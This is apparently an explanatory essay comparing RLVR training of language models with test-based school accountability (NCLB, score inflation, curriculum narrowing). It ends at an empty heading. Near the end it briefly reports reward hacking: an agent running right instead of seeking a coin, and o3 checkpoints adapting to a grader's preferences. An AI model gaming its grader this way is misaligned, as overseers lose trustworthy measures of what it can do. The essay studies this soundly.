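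Deshpande and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 3,680 game positions and tested them on ten creativity benchmarks and four reasoning benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly on eight of the ten creativity tests and got slightly worse at reasoning. The models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters improved substantially at reasoning but became less creative.

Only one model became more creative, so it is too early to say that creativity improves above a certain size. The experiment does show that RLVR doesn't have to make a model less creative, since the same game and reward made one model more creative and another less. It also shows how a checkable game can reward only part of creativity. A clue earns nothing for being original if the guesser doesn't understand it, so an obvious clue that works scores better than an imaginative one the guesser misses.

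### How far behind is open-ended work?

In October 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of expert interviews about what still prevented AI from automating most intellectual work. AISI says that models match human experts in some domains that are easy to check, including mathematics and coding, but that performance elsewhere "is lagging". It explains that easy checking gives developers a reliable reward to train on.

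Some of that assessment is out of date. Most of the experts also considered a lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming, but AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics. Progress has been fastest where answers are easy to check, so it may have widened the gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

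Writing and advice could be improving even as the gap between them and mathematics grows. The gap is hard to measure because proofs and essays have no common scale. AISI suggests looking for official wins in competitions that a program can't grade, such as certain essay prizes. A win would show that a model had reached a high standard, but a continued absence of wins wouldn't show that RLVR had held it back, since open-ended work could lag simply because developers have no equally reliable way to train on it.

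## What happened in schools to subjects and traits that were not tested?

Long before RLVR, governments began to reward schools for their pupils' scores in a few subjects that are easy to test. Critics warned that pupils would learn less science, history and art and would lose their curiosity. This is much like the worry that training on checkable tasks harms a model's writing and advice. Researchers have been testing the critics' warning since the 1990s.

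The best-known example of test-based accountability is the US No Child Left Behind Act (NCLB), which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002. NCLB required every state to test pupils in math and reading each year from third to eighth grade and at least once in high school. Schools had to make "adequate yearly progress" toward targets for the share of pupils who passed. If a school fell short for several years, its district had to let pupils transfer and offer them extra help such as tutoring, and could eventually close the school or replace its staff. Many states already had similar policies. *When Does Accountability Work?* (David Deming and colleagues, Education Next, 2016) reports that the number of states with rewards or sanctions for schools rose from 5 in 1994 to 36 in 2000.

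### Ten hours and two subjects

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard theory of how rewarding test scores affects untested work. It begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication so they could teach the basic skills on the test. In the main version of the model, a worker has several tasks and, apart from pay, cares only about the total effort they take. A higher reward for one task then always draws some effort away from the others.

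Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week for reading and science, and the state tests only reading. With $r$ hours of reading and $s$ hours of science, pupils learn $\sqrt{r}$ units of reading and $\sqrt{s}$ units of science, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. A teacher who cares equally about both subjects will spend five hours on each. If a bonus doubles the value of reading to the teacher, the teacher will choose the hours that maximize

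$$2\sqrt{r} + \sqrt{s}, \qquad r + s = 10$$

The best split is now eight hours of reading and two of science. Reading rises from 2.24 units to 2.83, and science falls from 2.24 to 1.41. If the bonus triples the value of reading, science gets one hour.

The prediction changes if learning one subject helps pupils learn the other. Pupils may need some knowledge of science to understand the passages on a reading test, which gives the teacher a reason to keep teaching science. Better readers may also learn more from a science textbook. If each unit of reading adds $k$ units of science, pupils learn $\sqrt{s} + k\sqrt{r}$ units of science, and this total can rise even when the teacher spends fewer hours on science.

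If studying one subject doesn't help pupils learn the other, the untested subject should lose teaching time and pupils should learn less of it. If it does help, the untested subject may keep its hours, or lose some without pupils learning less of it. So we can't tell from timetables alone whether pupils learned less.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when an important task is hard to measure, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus. They also suggest dividing the work, so that one teacher teaches basic skills and earns a bonus for test scores, while another teaches higher-level thinking for a fixed salary.

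### Where the time went

NCLB applied to every state at once, so researchers had no states without it to use for comparison. *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices* (Dee, Jacob and Schwartz, 2013) instead compared states that had no similar policy before NCLB with states that did, where the law should have changed less. It used a national survey that asked elementary and middle school teachers how many hours a week they spent on each subject. The table shows the estimated effect by 2008.

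| Subject | Share of time across the four subjects, 1999–2000 | Change due to NCLB |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and language | 47.6% | +2.3 points |
| Math | 26.1% | +1.3 points |
| Science | 12.5% | −1.7 points |
| Social studies | 13.7% | −1.9 points |

Math and reading together gained about 45 minutes a week. Science and social studies each lost more than 20 minutes, or about a seventh of their time. In schools where more than half of the pupils qualified for free lunches, social studies lost about a quarter of its time. Total time for the four subjects did not change detectably, so this looks like the displacement in the ten-hour example on a smaller scale.

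Most of the extra teaching time went to reading, but an earlier study by Dee and Jacob found no improvement in fourth-grade reading under NCLB. It found that NCLB raised fourth-grade math scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 59th percentile. If 30 extra minutes of reading a week did not visibly improve reading, losing 20 minutes of science may not have hurt science learning much.

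Dee and colleagues estimate that NCLB also raised annual school spending by about $570 per pupil, mostly on teaching. Teachers' pay and benefits rose by about $5,000 a year, while class sizes stayed about the same. State and local governments seem to have paid for most of this. A simple version of the model, with a fixed amount of effort to divide, leaves out this kind of response.

Surveys that asked educators about NCLB also found a shift toward tested subjects. In two national surveys by the Center on Education Policy, district officials said they had increased time for math and reading and reduced it for other subjects. Teachers in California, Georgia and Pennsylvania told researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, that the curriculum had narrowed. People who have heard that a law narrowed the curriculum may be more likely to report that it did, so these answers are weaker evidence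 than the hours teachers reported before and after the law. An older survey from Kentucky is less open to this objection, because the state tested math and science in different grades and teachers shifted time toward whichever subject was tested in their grade.

The evidence that the arts lost time is weaker. In a federal study, 90% of elementary teachers reported no change in time for arts education between the 2004–05 and 2006–07 school years. Teachers were more likely to report a decline in schools identified under NCLB as needing improvement. But the study began two years after the law took effect, so it would have missed any cuts schools made at the start.

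### Did pupils learn less science?

Chicago introduced its own accountability policy in 1996–97. Pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach a minimum score in math and reading to move up a grade, and schools with very low reading scores went on probation. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) compared pupils' scores before and after the policy, including scores in science and social studies, which carried no consequences.

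Florida graded its schools from A to F, mainly on math and reading. An F was embarrassing, and a second one within four years allowed pupils to leave with a voucher for a private school. In 2003 the state also gave fifth-graders a science test that did not affect the grade. *Building on the Basics* (Winters, Greene and Trivitt, 2008), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, covers about 150,000 of these pupils. It compares schools that had received an F the year before with schools that had received a D, adjusting for the points behind each grade.

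The study with the strongest design, *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011), randomly assigned 300 rural government schools in Andhra Pradesh, India, to three equal groups. Teachers in one group could earn bonuses for their own pupils' gains in math and language, teachers in another for their whole school's gains, and teachers in the third received no bonuses. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary. The table shows the combined effect of the two bonus schemes after two years, alongside the results from Chicago and Florida, with all effects in standard deviations.

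| Place | Math | Reading or language | Science (no stakes) | Social studies (no stakes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Florida | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 | No test |
| India | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Scores in the untested subjects rose in all three places. Jacob describes Chicago's teachers as shifting away from science and social studies, but the evidence is that scores in these subjects rose more slowly than in math and reading. Similarly, a model's writing can fall behind its mathematics without getting worse.

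Chicago's weakest pupils shared little, if any, of the average gain in science. Pupils in the lowest tenth gained about 0.08 standard deviations less than pupils in the top half. In reading, they gained at least as much as stronger pupils. They were the most likely to have to repeat a grade, so schools had the most reason to give them extra math and reading in place of science.

Chicago's science results are also less certain than its math and reading results. Jacob could compare math and reading scores with several years of earlier trends and with other cities. For fourth- and eighth-grade science and social studies, he compared only one group of pupils from before the policy with one group from after it. If science scores were already rising, the policy may have slowed that rise. On the other hand, some of the math and reading gain was score inflation (scores rose more than learning did),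 so the difference in real learning between tested and untested subjects was probably smaller than the table suggests.

The Florida comparison has a different weakness. All the schools in it were under the same accountability system, and the F schools were just under more pressure. If every school in Florida had cut back on science when the state began grading schools, comparing F schools with D schools would not show the loss. The same applies to a national study that Dee and colleagues review, in which scores on low-stakes reading and science tests rose by up to 0.07 standard deviations in schools that were close to missing their NCLB target. The Indian experiment avoids this problem because its randomly assigned comparison schools had no bonuses.

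### When does the help outweigh the lost time?

Science scores might improve for two reasons even when a policy leaves science out. Pupils who read and calculate better may find science easier, or the pressure may improve the whole school, from lesson planning to discipline. Winters and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by adjusting for each pupil's gains in math and reading. The effect of an F grade on science scores then fell from 0.087 to 0.001. They concluded that the gains in science probably came from the gains in math and reading.

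Muralidharan and Sundararaman found much the same in India. Once they adjusted for pupils' progress in math and language, the bonus schools did no better in science and social studies than the other schools. Progress in language mattered more than progress in math, especially for social studies.

Neither adjustment can rule out the second explanation. If better management at a school raises scores in every subject, adjusting for its pupils' gains in math and reading will remove that effect too. Winters and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish the cause. Still, reading plausibly helps with science, particularly on a written test.

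Returning to the ten-hour example shows how much help science would need. When the bonus moves the teacher from five hours of each subject to eight and two, science loses 0.82 units directly, while reading gains 0.59. If the teacher ignores the help between subjects when dividing the hours, pupils learn more science overall only if

$$k > \frac{0.82}{0.59} \approx 1.39$$

Each unit of reading would have to add about 1.4 units of science, which is a lot to expect from reading lessons. But suppose the teacher used to be idle for part of the day, and the bonus also raises total teaching time from 10 hours to 15. With the same priorities, the teacher spends 12 hours on reading and 3 on science. Science loses only 0.50 units directly and reading gains 1.23, so a $k$ of 0.41 is enough to offset the loss.

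The Indian schools were close to this second case. In a national study of India's primary schools, a quarter of teachers were absent on a given day and fewer than half were teaching. The bonuses did not noticeably improve attendance, but the teachers who came to school taught more and better. Pupils also had a lot to gain from learning basic skills, since nearly 60% of rural children aged 6 to 14 could not read at a second-grade level. A child who cannot read the science textbook may well learn more science from an extra reading lesson than from an extra science lesson.

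A fluent reader with a hardworking teacher has much less to gain. The benefit also depends on the untested subject. Reading is useful in history and science, but it is unlikely to make up for a canceled music lesson. None of the three studies measured learning in art or music. The subjects they did measure were the ones most likely to benefit from reading and math.

Incentives can also fail to increase effort. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite two experiments, in New York and Tennessee, that found no effect of teacher bonuses on pupils' learning. In a Kenyan experiment, scores rose while teachers could earn a bonus, but pupils did not keep the gains after the bonuses ended.

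### Interest, anxiety and behavior

Opponents of testing worried about traits as well as subjects. *The Effects of No Child Left Behind on Children's Socioemotional Outcomes* (Whitney and Candelaria, 2017) followed a national sample of children who were in kindergarten in 1998–99 and, like the study by Dee and colleagues, used differences between states to estimate the effect of high-stakes testing. The children's answers to questions about themselves gave ten measures of attention and behavior; sadness, loneliness and academic anxiety; and interest and confidence in reading, math and school in general. High-stakes testing had no consistent significant effect on these measures.

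This is some evidence against the critics' more alarming claims, especially the prediction that testing would make children anxious or put them off school. It is weaker evidence about the traits the critics named. A child's interest in reading is related to curiosity, but none of the ten outcomes measures creative thinking or the ability to explain an idea. Children may also be poor judges of their own attention and behavior.

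The evidence on pupils' engagement is less certain. Dee and colleagues combined teachers' answers about problems such as absence, lateness and apathy into one measure of engagement. In their preferred analysis, NCLB improved engagement by 0.22 standard deviations, and by 0.55 in schools with many poor pupils. This analysis assumes that each group of states would have continued along its earlier trend. Without that assumption, both estimates fell to 0.02. They used only two survey rounds from before NCLB, 1993–94 and 1999–2000, so the earlier trend is a line through two points. I would not put much weight on the larger estimates. The shift in teaching time is more trustworthy, because it was 3.6 points with the assumption and 3.0 without it.

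*Is Accountability Healthy for Students?*, a conference paper, mentions other research that found harm. Work by Holbein and Ladd links accountability pressure to more risky behavior among pupils, and a study by Yin found that teenage girls took part in fewer physical education classes after accountability policies began. The drop in physical education resembles the loss of time in science and social studies, since none of these subjects counted toward a school's rating.

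### College and earnings in Texas

Researchers can check how pupils fare as adults, even though they can't list every trait a test might miss. If schools raised scores by neglecting something that matters for college or work, their pupils should eventually do worse there. Texas is a good place to look because its school accountability policy began in 1993 and became a model for NCLB.

Texas rated each high school mainly by pass rates on tests of reading, writing and math. The rating depended on the school's lowest pass rate for any group of pupils in any subject, and that subject was usually math. To avoid the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", a school needed a pass rate of at least 25% in 1995, and the threshold rose by five points a year to 50% in 2000. The threshold for a better rating, "Recognized", rose from 70% to 80%. A school could therefore be safe one year and at risk the next without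 any change in its pupils.

Deming and colleagues used these changes to compare pupils who attended the same school in different years, some when it was close to a threshold and others when it was almost certain to get the middle rating, "Acceptable". In years when a school risked the lowest rating, its pupils were 0.37 percentage points more likely to finish a four-year college degree and earned about 1% more at age 25.

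Only pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam benefited. The table compares how the two kinds of pressure affected them.

| Outcome | School trying to avoid "Low-Performing" | School trying to reach "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at age 25 | About +$300 | −$748 |

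The gain in degrees was large for this group, about 30% of its usual rate. Across the state, though, the gains and losses for weak pupils roughly canceled out, because the losses were larger per pupil but affected fewer pupils. Neither kind of pressure had a detectable effect on stronger pupils.

Pupils in the schools that risked the lowest rating took more math courses, including courses beyond the level of the test. Adjusting for this coursework reduced the effects on degrees and earnings almost to zero, which suggests that pupils benefited from learning more math. Any loss from what these schools neglected to make room for math did not outweigh the benefit by age 25. As in Florida, though, all the schools were already subject to an accountability policy, so the study can't show whether pupils would have been better off without it.

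The two kinds of school seem to have differed because one could more easily raise its rating without teaching more. Texas did not count the scores of pupils in special education. A typical school at risk of the lowest rating had about 210 pupils in a grade, of whom 44%, or about 90, had failed the eighth-grade math exam. It could not move that many into special education, so it had to teach them. A typical school close to "Recognized" had about 114 pupils in a grade, of whom 16%, or about 18, had failed. Reclassifying a few of them could be enough to reach the higher rating.

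Pressure to reach a "Recognized" rating more than doubled the chance that some of these schools would move a weak pupil into special education, from about 2% to more than 4%. These pupils no longer had to meet the normal graduation requirements, and they later took less math.

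## What happened in schools to untested skills within the tested subjects?

Teachers can report how many hours they spend on science, so researchers can see when those hours fall. Losses of skills within math or reading are harder to detect, because the official score may be rising. A pupil who has practiced finding areas from diagrams may get a better math score and still be unable to explain why the method works.

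### How scores rise faster than learning

A test can include only a sample of what pupils should know about a subject. The score is a fair estimate of how well they know the rest as long as nobody can predict the sample. But test developers often reuse topics and question formats, partly to keep scores comparable from year to year, and teachers come to expect them.

*Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025), a chapter in the handbook *Educational Measurement*, describes two common ways teachers respond to accountability tests. In "reallocation", they spend more time on the parts of a subject that the test covers and less on the others. In "coaching", they teach tricks that raise scores but are not part of the subject, such as crossing out implausible answers to a multiple-choice question. Both can cause score inflation, in which scores rise more than learning does.

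Suppose a math course has 50 topics, the test always covers the same ten, and pupils can answer half of the questions on any topic. Their teacher then concentrates on the tested topics until pupils can answer 80% of those questions. Their test score rises by 30 percentage points, however well or badly they know the other 40 topics.

| Success on the 40 untested topics | Test score | Success across the whole course | Score inflation |
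|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 55% | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Stays at 50% | 80% | 56% | 24 points |
| Falls to 45% | 80% | 52% | 28 points |
| Falls to 40% | 80% | 48% | 32 points |

If the test covers a share $w$ of the subject, and success changes by $\Delta T$ on the tested part and $\Delta U$ on the untested part, then

$$\text{inflation} = (1-w)(\Delta T - \Delta U)$$

Inflation therefore occurs whenever pupils improve more on the tested part than on the untested part, even if they improve on both. In the example, they end up knowing less math overall only if their success on the untested topics falls below 42.5%. Inflated scores exaggerate progress, but they don't show that any skill got worse.

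Researchers measure score inflation with an audit test, a second test of the same subject that carries no direct rewards or sanctions for schools or teachers. In the United States, this is usually the federal National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP).

### A district that changed its test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports an early audit in a large, poor urban district. Until 1986, the district gave its third-graders a commercial multiple-choice test, then switched to a similar one. In 1990, the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The scores below are grade equivalents, on which 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade and 0.1 is about a month of school.

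| Test | Year | Math score of the median school |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, with stakes | 1986 | 4.25 |
| New test, with stakes | 1987 | 3.7 |
| New test, with stakes | 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test, without stakes | 1990 | 3.8 |

In the official results, the schools' scores fell by half a year in 1987 and recovered by 1990. Part of the drop probably came from the new test's more recent and tougher national norms. But on the old test, pupils in 1990 scored about four months below those in 1986, so much of the recovery seems to have come from familiarity with the new test.

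About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, which allows a more direct comparison. In math, the typical pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on the new test and at the 51st on the old one. The gap was 13 percentile points in vocabulary but only 4 in reading. Reading scores had also fallen when the district changed tests, but they had barely recovered, so they were less inflated.

Pupils might not have tried as hard on a test that didn't count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a second version of the new test, also without stakes. The typical pupil scored at the 78th percentile in math on both versions. Low motivation is therefore an unlikely explanation, and so is drilling on the exact questions, although the extra practice may have hidden a small effect.

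*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on score inflation, objects that the evidence is thin and that this study names neither the district nor the tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised anonymity because districts considered the study politically risky, and one district withdrew weeks before testing was due to begin. Without those names, outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. The results were also preliminary and covered only one grade in one district.

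### State tests and the national test

Comparisons between state tests and NAEP don't depend on an anonymous district. Ho and Polikoff review several, with the gains in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Gain on the state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| New York, eighth-grade math, 2005–2009 | More than 0.5 | Less than 0.1 |
| 26 states, 2003–2005 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Four states, math, 1992–2003 | 0.09 a year | 0.05 a year |
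| Four states, reading, 1992–2003 | 0.06 a year | 0.02 a year |

State scores rose faster than NAEP scores in every case, but such a gap can have other causes. Weaker pupils may begin to miss the state test, or pupils may start trying harder on it. Teachers may also follow the state's curriculum more closely, including material that NAEP does not cover, in which case some of the extra gain is real learning.

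We also can't tell from the gap what happened to untested skills. As a rough illustration, suppose New York's gains were 0.5 on the state test and 0.1 on NAEP, and that the two scales are comparable. If the state test covered a fifth of the material on NAEP, pupils' performance on the rest would have stayed the same. If it covered half, their performance on the rest would have fallen by 0.3.

In Texas, the gap became a political issue. In 2000, a team at RAND praised the state's gains on NAEP. Two weeks before that year's presidential election, in which Governor George W. Bush was a candidate, another RAND team questioned the much larger gains on the state's own test, as Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts. But the second team's paper, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* by Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, also reports that Texas fourth-graders improved significantly more in NAEP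 math than fourth-graders nationally. Both teams could be right if Texas pupils made real progress in some areas and the state test exaggerated it.

Some of the inflation is fraud. Ho and Polikoff cite a 2003 study by Jacob and Levitt, who looked for suspicious patterns in Chicago's test scores and concluded that about 5% of teachers had probably cheated. In Atlanta, 11 teachers were convicted of racketeering after a cheating scandal. But cheating at Chicago's rate could not explain a gap as large as New York's. Even if it raised scores in 5% of classes by one standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations.

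### Did pupils learn more under No Child Left Behind?

Because NAEP has no direct stakes for schools, its scores can also show how much of the improvement was real. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) used them to estimate the law's effects. In fourth grade, as described earlier, there was a clear gain in math but no reliable gain in reading. In eighth grade, the estimated gain in math was 0.10 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and more limited data showed no effect on reading.

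Fourth graders gained in all five areas of the math test. The gains were largest in algebra and in numbers and operations (0.26 each), and smallest in geometry (0.17) and measurement (0.16). More pupils also reached NAEP's "proficient" level, which is harder to reach than almost any state's passing standard. If teachers were neglecting parts of the math curriculum, this did not cause a decline in any of these broad areas.

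NAEP measures two reading skills, reading for information and reading literature, and neither clearly improved. Dee and Jacob note, however, that reading scores moved up and down before the law took effect, which makes its influence hard to estimate.

In 2011, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed 15 incentive programs, judging them mainly by scores on low-stakes tests. *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by the committee's chair and two colleagues, reports that programs that rewarded or sanctioned schools raised achievement by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. This figure is an average across grades and subjects, so the gain could have been larger in fourth-grade math, with little or none in reading.

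Most other incentives had smaller effects. Bonuses for teachers in Nashville had an effect of 0.04, which was not statistically significant even on the test that determined the bonuses. Cash for pupils in New York City had an effect of 0.01. High-school exit exams did not raise NAEP scores, and they lowered graduation rates by about two percentage points.

Ho and Polikoff reach a more favorable conclusion about school accountability. They point to newer studies with better methods, and argue that a gain of 0.2 standard deviations is not small, especially if it accumulates as pupils move through school. But some of the newer studies they review, in Louisiana, Michigan and New York State, found no benefit, or even found harm. The case for real gains is strongest in elementary-school math.

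### A bonus that improved only the rewarded exam

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a randomized experiment in Kenya that offered primary-school teachers prizes based on their pupils' exam scores. Scores rose on the exams that determined the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions but did not come to school more often or assign more homework.

This result was very different from the one in Andhra Pradesh, where bonuses for math and language also raised scores in science and social studies. The content of the tests may be part of the reason. The Indian tests included both textbook-style questions and questions designed to measure understanding, and pupils improved on both. Preparing for such a test may be more useful than practicing for a predictable exam. But the programs also differed in their rules and settings, so the comparison can't show which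 feature was responsible.

### Explanation and extended writing

Skills that a test rarely or never covers are most at risk. Jennings and Bearak (2014), whose work Ho and Polikoff cite, found that pupils did better on questions about standards (the state's official list of what pupils should learn) that earlier state tests had covered often. We would expect this pattern if teachers reallocated time to the standards tested most often, although test developers may also choose to test the easier standards more often.

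In a 2011 analysis, Polikoff and colleagues compared 138 sets of state standards with the corresponding tests in math, science and English. The tests demanded less complex thinking than the standards did, and they left out some areas year after year. According to Ho and Polikoff, state tests in this period also gave writing too little weight compared with reading. Test developers have practical reasons to leave out complex skills, which are difficult to test without giving pupils more time or having them do some research and writing.

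Koretz and colleagues tested some of these skills directly. They wrote an alternative test that matched the content of the district's new one but included open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. Because such questions are harder, the researchers used results from pupils in two other districts to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. After this adjustment, the district's pupils scored 15 percentile points lower on the alternative test in math and 7 points lower in reading.

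These pupils were therefore worse at answering unfamiliar and open-ended questions than their official scores suggested. Nobody had given the alternative test before the district raised the stakes, so the results don't show whether pupils had become worse at such questions. They might have improved a little on these questions and much more on the official test.

There is better evidence about how extended writing was taught than about what pupils learned. In *The Testing Trap* (2002), George Hillocks described how writing tests in some states encouraged teachers to drill pupils in formulaic essays. A pupil who learns to produce an introduction, three supporting paragraphs and a conclusion may satisfy the graders without learning to develop an argument, though the formula might help a pupil who previously wrote very little. Hillocks studied the tests and the teaching, so the book can't show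 whether pupils' writing got better or worse overall.

Haney's *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education* offers some evidence of a decline, but its figures don't establish that writing declined. Between 1994 and 1997, the share of Texas students who passed all three parts of the state's high-school exit exam (reading, writing and math) rose by 20%. On a separate college-readiness test covering the same subjects, the share who passed every part fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. However, different groups of students take the two tests, and the fall could have come entirely from reading or math.

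NAEP doesn't resolve the question either. No Child Left Behind required states to take part only in its reading and math tests, so NAEP has tested writing less regularly. Its science test helps somewhat because it includes an experiment that pupils carry out with real materials. Dee and Jacob found no significant effect of the law on science scores and could rule out changes larger than about 0.1 standard deviations. But the overall score could hide a change in practical skill, since the test also covers facts and concepts.

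### Tests worth teaching to

Supporters of accountability often accept that teachers will teach to the test and want to make the test worth teaching to. If the test requires pupils to write and explain, teachers have a reason to spend time on those skills.

Kentucky's state test in the 1990s relied heavily on written answers and made little use of multiple choice. FairTest, a group that campaigns for better assessment, praised these features in *Kentucky's Assessment Program* and rated the program among the best in the country. But scores rose so quickly that RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* investigated whether the improvement was real. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but fell slightly on NAEP.

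Requiring written answers therefore doesn't prevent score inflation. Teachers can learn what graders look for in an explanation, just as they can learn which topics a multiple-choice test covers. Kentucky's pupils may still have written more than they would have under a multiple-choice test, but NAEP reading scores would not necessarily show the benefit.

Later tests came closer to covering the harder skills. In the 2010s, two groups of states developed tests for the Common Core, shared standards in math and English. Doorey and Polikoff compared these tests with the one in Massachusetts, which many considered the best existing state test. The new tests put more emphasis on close reading, research and writing about texts. They still left out speaking and listening, and their math questions were less complex than the standards required.

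There is also some evidence that teaching responds to standards and tests, but slowly. When researchers ask teachers in detail what they taught, the answers match state standards poorly, though the match generally improves over time, especially in math. Teachers report a much closer match when researchers simply ask whether they follow the standards. A new test may therefore change what teachers think they are teaching more than what pupils do in class.

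The National Research Council committee recommended sampling each subject broadly and continually changing the content and format of the questions. In the 50-topic example, if the test covered ten topics chosen at random each year, a teacher could no longer gain 30 points by concentrating on a fixed set. Varying the test doesn't help with a skill it never samples, such as speaking, and it makes scores from different years harder to compare.

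The economist Derek Neal proposes two tests to avoid this problem. One would measure progress, stay much the same from year to year, and carry no direct stakes for schools or teachers. The other would carry the stakes and change substantially each year, so that teachers could not predict it. Koretz and Beguin propose the cheaper alternative of putting audit questions in the official test. Some would cover neglected parts of the subject, and others would ask about familiar material in an unfamiliar way. If pupils improved on the usual questions but not on these, officials would know that the score was inflated. Later work by Koretz and colleagues found the idea promising but hard to carry out, because official tests have little room for extra questions. Test developers may also have neglected some skills because good questions about them cost more to write.

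## How far does the evidence from schools carry over to models?

Researchers applied Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of the teacher with several tasks to AI before the term RLVR existed. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that too much focus on a measurable task may degrade an AI system's performance on an unmeasurable one, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) extends the theory to current models. But the theory describes a worker who divides limited effort between tasks, and it isn't obvious that anything in RLVR divides effort this way.

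### What replaces the lost hours?

When American schools gave more time to math and reading, they took it from science and social studies. A model has no weekly timetable, so extra training on mathematics doesn't take time away from essays. The model can still lose a skill if that training changes weights the skill depends on, or if it reinforces a habit that works in mathematics and that the model also applies elsewhere.

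Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found both effects within mathematics. They trained three small models with GRPO on about 40,000 problems. Learning to solve some problems made the models less likely to produce the correct solutions they had given to other problems before training, and this interference grew during training. The Qwen models could solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, so the models gradually stopped writing code. Code had worked better on the Minerva benchmark, and the models got worse at the problems they used to solve with code, although their overall first-attempt accuracy rose.

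Training a model on one task can overwrite its other skills, whereas a reading lesson doesn't overwrite what a child knows about science. The evidence is mixed on whether this happens to skills far from the training task. Shenfeld and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty to train a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and its scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also preserved more of such a model's internal circuits than imitation did, though the model learned the new task more slowly.

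However, *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that open reasoning models had become worse at perception and faithfulness. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between a model's distance from its starting behavior and how much it forgot was 0.52, so distance accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in forgetting.

A school's timetable shows which subjects lost time, but a model's training schedule doesn't show which skills might suffer, so researchers have to test those skills directly. Most of the benchmarks in these studies have fixed answers, so they might not detect a change in how readily a model expresses uncertainty.

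### Skills the model already has

A child who misses a year of science has to learn the material later, but a model learns to write essays and give advice before RLVR begins. RLVR is therefore more likely to suppress these skills than to keep the model from learning them.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the difference with an artificial language. In one experiment, each symbol had six interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model on text that used only three. The model soon almost stopped producing the other three, but when they appeared in its input, it still understood them well enough to predict what came next. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training. A model pretrained on two human languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar pattern.

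Suppression took time proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of each update), while erosion of the underlying knowledge took time proportional to $1/\eta^2$. With a learning rate a tenth as large, suppression would take 10 times as many steps and erosion 100 times as many. Random noise in the updates caused the slow erosion, so a long training run could eventually destroy a skill that a short run only suppressed. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and the timescales may be different for RLVR.

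Another experiment tested how easily a suppressed skill comes back. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model trained repeatedly on the same solutions lost much more of its reasoning during later fine-tuning than a model trained on them once. Nudging the first model to reason recovered 41% of the extra loss after ordinary instruction tuning, but only 6.5% after training on bare answers. The researchers then trained it for twenty updates on examples that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. This recovered 98% of the extra loss after instruction tuning and 97% after training on bare answers. The model evidently still had the mathematics, but a user who could only change the prompt would have recovered much less of it.

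Pupils' gains from drilling can be fragile too. *Cramming* (2021) studied pupils who failed an exam and could retake it soon afterward. Intensive preparation raised their scores by 0.14 standard deviations, but only about 30% of the gain, or 0.04, remained a year later. Pupils forget with time, whereas a model's weights change only with further training. Researchers should therefore test whether a model's gains are fragile after the later training stages.

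### Does a model know what the test rewards?

Teachers study past tests and deliberately prepare pupils for the next one. RLVR can produce similar results without any such intention. Højmark and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. Training reinforced whatever behavior earned the reward, which didn't require the agent to represent the reward's purpose.

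The late o3 checkpoints were more like teachers because information that the grader had different preferences changed their behavior, even though the researchers had not rewarded the new behavior.

This affects which school remedies might work for models. Announcing a less predictable test can change a teacher's plans before anyone takes it. A similar announcement might change a model that tries to please its grader, if the model believes it. It would not change an agent that simply runs to the right. That agent would need new training levels with the coin in other places. Many RLVR habits could be like the agent's, including guessing when "I don't know" gets no reward.

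### The developer as the school

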